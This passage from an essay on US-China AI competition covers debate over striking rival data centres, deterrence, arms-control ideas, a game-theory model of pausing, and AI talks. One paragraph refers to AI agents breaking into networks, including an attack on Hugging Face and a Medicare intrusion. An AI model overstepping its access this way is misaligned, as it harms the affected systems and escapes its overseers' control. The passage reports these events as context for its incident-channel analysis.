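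The headlines had some basis, though, since Stokes discussed ways of intervening that ranged from diplomacy to military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that a country falling behind could try to sabotage its rival's AGI through infiltration or hacking, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes called bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*.

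He drew more attention to the subject at an online event in early September, where he said that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. A Hong Kong newspaper reported his remarks together with the discussion of strikes, and other outlets shortened the story. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, described the strikes as a proposal, when they had been an option for study.

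William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called attacking data centres for what they might do "the height of recklessness". In China, 华侨网's commentary *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) acknowledged that a think-tank report is not government policy, but said that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, saw talk of an attack as a sign of American anxiety, according to 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026).

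The most belligerent response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese nationalist newspaper *Global Times*. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), he argued that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should then strike American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

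Hu wrote as a private citizen and said he wanted to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear. His plan would be extremely dangerous to carry out, because American officers watching an intercontinental missile approach could not tell whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear and would have little time to decide what to do. A strike meant to delay an AI project could therefore lead to the nuclear crisis that both governments want to avoid.

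Neither government endorsed these ideas. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) noted that the two countries were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety. But the episode shows that a threat can arise without anyone in power making it. An American analyst recommended an exercise, news reports described it as a bombing plan, and within days a prominent Chinese commentator was calling for missiles aimed at the United States. If governments held such exercises in secret and word leaked, their rivals would have more reason for alarm.

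## What would preserve the incentive not to strike first?

The most dependable measures are those a state can take alone: keeping nuclear forces that would survive an attack, building AI projects that could recover from one, and improving its ability to identify an attacker. Limits on AI would more directly address the fear of a rival's rise, but governments would struggle to enforce them, especially as training comes to need fewer chips. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, but not to limit what either builds.

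A government deciding whether to strike first weighs four things, and most proposals work mainly on one of them.

| What the measure changes | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The gain from striking | Spare data centres, nuclear forces that are hard to destroy | They are expensive and can alarm the rival |
| The cost of striking | Threats of retaliation, better attribution | Small covert attacks may go unpunished |
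| The fear of being struck | Promises of restraint, human control of weapons | Outsiders can hardly check them |
| The expected shift in power | Slower or shared AI development | Each side has reasons to cheat |

### Making a strike less useful

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protect the target, threaten to respond, or reassure the rival. Protection includes shooting down missiles, hiding or hardening data centres, and spreading work over several sites so that no single loss is crippling. Suppose a raid is worthwhile only if it delays the victim by at least four years. If spare chips and backup copies would let the victim recover in two, the raid is no longer worthwhile.

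The owner has to pay for protection whether or not anyone attacks, and tighter security slows research. Mueller expects private companies to resist these sacrifices unless they are convinced of the danger. An attacker can also target whatever remains unprotected, such as a chip factory, a power line or a group of researchers. Mueller's first approach also includes destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, but that could start the war it was meant to prevent.

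Frelinger and Mueller base a whole strategy, AGI Rideout, on resilience. The United States would prepare to avoid disaster whatever course the race took, rather than try to win it or slow it down. It would make its AI industry harder to cripple and learn to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons quickly. A country that could do both would have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to attack the leader.

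Rideout would work less well if a rival used its lead to produce new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. It also conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Backup copies and spare sites are probably less provocative, however, than moving the largest data centre underground.

Spending on resilience may also partly pay for itself. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI accidents will be a normal part of life, and that even a modest advantage in coping with them could grow into a decisive competitive advantage.

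**Nuclear forces.** The incentive to strike first can depend more on how countries arrange their warheads than on how many they have. Suppose two countries each have 100 land-based missiles with ten warheads apiece, and destroying a missile in its silo takes two warheads. Either country could destroy all 1,000 of the other's warheads by firing 20 missiles. If every missile carried a single warhead, an attacker would need 200 warheads to destroy the other's 100, but would have only 100. The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to remove multiple warheads from their land-based missiles, but the treaty never took effect.

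Fearon warns that if AI weakened today's nuclear deterrents, states would build new weapons to restore them, and that this arms race could create new dangers. For example, more submarines would make a country harder to disarm, but submarine missiles are now accurate enough to threaten a rival's silos. Decoys and sturdier communications would be safer first steps because they don't improve a country's ability to attack.

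### Making a strike more costly

Threatening retaliation may cost a great power less than protecting its AI facilities, because it already pays for armed forces that can retaliate. Mueller thinks these forces do much to discourage a large attack on American or Chinese AI facilities. But nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a sabotaged training run. A threat to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter a country that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker project to destroy the leader's.

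A government could make its threats more believable by announcing exactly what would trigger retaliation, but a rival would then know how far it could safely go. The government could also put AI facilities near cities, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate, but MAIM's supporters want them built away from cities.

Better attribution has fewer drawbacks. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from covert sabotage and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the victim has a 10 per cent chance of identifying the culprit, the attacker expects to lose only 10, so sabotage is worthwhile. At 30 per cent, the expected loss rises to 30, which exceeds the gain. Mueller calls the ability to identify attackers "unequivocally desirable", and it also makes a country less likely to retaliate against the wrong target.

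### Making it safer to wait

Neither protection nor threats will stop a government that expects peace to ruin it. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. Reassurance is meant to make peace look better, perhaps through joint research, shared technology or openness about what each side is building. Mueller thinks such rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. He also warns that a bad reputation takes a long time to improve and that governments can withdraw rewards.

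The leading country could offer reassurance with little effort by following Mueller's advice not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. Companies seeking investment, however, have strong reasons to exaggerate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing the competition as a race.

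In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also proposes that each country gather better intelligence on the other's progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society more resilient.

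Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. If he is right, governments will have time to respond without force. But if one project pulled far ahead within weeks, its rivals would be most tempted to break their promise not to strike first just when it mattered most. Governments may also find it hard to distinguish a country trying to keep up from one trying to win.

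**Human control.** Governments may also fear an attack that no human chose. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that people cannot stop the escalation. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour.

In November 2024, President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, President Trump and Xi went further two years later, agreeing that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

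These promises are hard to check, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer can overrule a computer. A president with five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is also in control only in a narrow sense. Human control means more when a country's weapons would survive an attack, because its leaders then have time to think.

### Would a faster race be safer?

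In her chapter of a joint work with colleagues, Kreps says she thinks a faster and more open race to AGI might be safer. She compares the uncertain period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, she argues, governments could use it to forecast how a blockade or sanctions might lead to war. If rivals' systems produced similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other. Her argument assumes that each side reveals enough, such as test results and the size of its data centres, for the other to follow its progress.

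Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries rushing to be first neglect safety. In 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated that the companies might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got a few days or weeks to examine them. Governments would also be short of time. The Cold War powers did not set up a nuclear hotline until after the Cuban missile crisis, and Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

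Events in 2026 fit Brundage's account better. Progress has been fast, but companies have kept much of it hidden, reportedly including their strongest models. But Kreps's case for openness does not depend on speed. Governments could also share test results in a slower race, and would have more time to act on what they learned. Kreps could reply that a slower race also gives governments more time to become secretive again.

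### Can governments limit AI itself?

Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why states accepted nuclear inspections. By contrast, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Software that organises deliveries can also coordinate drones, so inspectors would have to examine it closely to know what it was for, and doing so could reveal military and commercial secrets.

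They would therefore regulate how armed forces use AI, and make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones. Rockets provide a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in remote underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground. The silos were mainly meant to protect the missiles, but they also made missiles easy to distinguish from space rockets.

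Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to create similar differences in AI. Military systems might carry digital watermarks, run on special chips and record their reasoning so that people could check it. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to get advanced military AI from its members. Companies might join because staying out would cost them business. The American chemical industry accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

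A member could still cheat by removing the watermark or using an ordinary civilian model in war. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small, brief advantage and if the first country to get AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. The cartel might therefore help manage an arms race in drones, but it would probably fail if governments believed that AGI would decide who dominated the world. It also would not stop small groups from downloading civilian models.

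**Counting chips.** Brundage is more hopeful about checking the largest AI projects. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and each chip can do only so many calculations a second. Inspectors who knew where the chips were could ask their owners to account for how they had used them. This would aim to leave very little "dark compute", or unaccounted-for computing power. Special hardware might confirm some of the owners' answers without revealing their secrets. A country that broke the rules could lose access to new chips.

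If a country had a million advanced chips, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. To rule out a secret run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent of the country's computing power. If training became ten times as efficient, they would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips could then no longer enforce a limit, though it might have delayed the danger for several years.

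**When a pause serves both sides.** *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a country does better by racing to superintelligence depends on how bad it would be to lose control of the technology. Critics of a moratorium say that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the paper's model, two countries each choose to race or to pause for safety. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, which harms both countries equally.

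In the model, a safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version a safe loss is worth 0. If the countries are evenly matched and fairly sure of what it takes to build superintelligence, a country that races alone has an 82 per cent chance of winning. The average results below come from the model's formulas.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
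|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When the cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, each country prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause too. When the cost is 10, each should pause even if the other races. The outcome changes at costs of about 1.6 and 8.9.

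Mutual restraint is harder when one country has a clear lead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries paused, and the penalty for losing control were 2.5. The leader would be better off pausing whatever its rival did, but the rival would be better off racing, because it could catch up only by taking risks.

The "pause" in this model is temporary, since one of the countries still builds superintelligence safely in the end. The model also assumes that the countries agree about the cost and cannot attack each other. Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. As evidence, they point to opinion polls and to the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But in the model, a government's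 choice depends on how it compares the danger with the prize, so a government that put the cost at 1 would race even if the true cost were 10.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a milder American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A generation that would otherwise take six months would then take eight or nine. Amodei opposes a general pause.

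A law that slowed American AI development would give China more time to adapt or negotiate, which should make a preventive attack less tempting. But the law would not bind Chinese developers, so Americans who feared losing their lead would have reason to oppose it unless China adopted a similar rule.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would be shaping regulation to serve itself. Large companies can afford testing and paperwork more easily than new competitors, and Vaynman and Volpe also warn that AI rules could protect the leading companies. But a rule that benefits those companies can still reduce the danger. Congress could limit the benefit by exempting small developers whose models are not dangerous and by having the government choose the evaluators.

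### What have the United States and China agreed?

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called these the first under the Trump administration, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on them in September. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. If China suspects this is their main purpose, it may reveal less.

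When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement. The American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one refers to AI. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

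An incident channel could help if American AI agents broke into a Chinese government network by mistake. But a government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face and slow to report the Medicare intrusion. Each country would need rules requiring its companies to report quickly. The channel would also be more credible in a crisis if both governments had already used it to admit minor accidents.

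Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

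The United States had also tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China shortly before the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought these restrictions would test the improved relations. The agreements so far may reduce the risk of war through accident or misunderstanding, but the chip restrictions help the United States keep its lead, which could give China more reason to fear a lasting shift in power.

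### Can states keep AI from small groups without alarming their rivals?

If a few well-guarded laboratories hold all the strongest AI, terrorists and criminals will have a harder time getting it. But rival states may then fear permanent domination, and a faction that controls the laboratories could use them to seize power. If developers release their strongest models to everyone, no state is likely to dominate for long, but small groups get the models too.

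The conflict is only partial, because the danger of a first strike depends on how far one state is ahead of its rivals, while the danger from small groups depends on how far states are ahead of those groups. If China matched each American advance within two months and small groups took a year, neither country could exploit a lead for long, and both would have about ten months to strengthen their defences.

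Keeping small groups a year behind would require sacrifices. Chinese companies, which release the best open-weight models, would have to hold back the most dangerous ones and could lose influence abroad as a result. Other countries might also fear domination by the United States and China together.

Protecting AI models from thieves does not require hiding their abilities from a rival government. Brundage compares this to nuclear security, where the United States and China each prefer that the other's weapons be well guarded. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has published a similar argument that neither country benefits if small groups acquire the abilities of advanced state laboratories. Fearon also sees a common interest, but he expects cooperation to be extremely difficult because the same AI has so many peaceful uses.

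| Measure | Danger from small groups | Rivals' reasons to strike first |
|---|---|---|
| One secret national AI project | Lower | Stronger |
| Releasing the strongest models to everyone | Higher | Weaker, if rivals can use them equally well |
| Guarding models from thieves while sharing test results with rivals | Lower | Weaker, if rivals believe the results |
| Faster software repairs | Lower | Little change |
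| Better attribution | Lower | Weaker, because states are less likely to blame one another |
| Nuclear forces that are harder to destroy | No change | Weaker |

Without anyone else's agreement, a government can repair software faster, get better at tracing attacks to their source, and provide air filters and vaccines to protect people from a small group's biological attack. But a country that secretly vaccinated only its own people against a dangerous disease might seem to be preparing to use that disease as a weapon. Sharing the vaccine with its rivals would remove that suspicion and protect more people.
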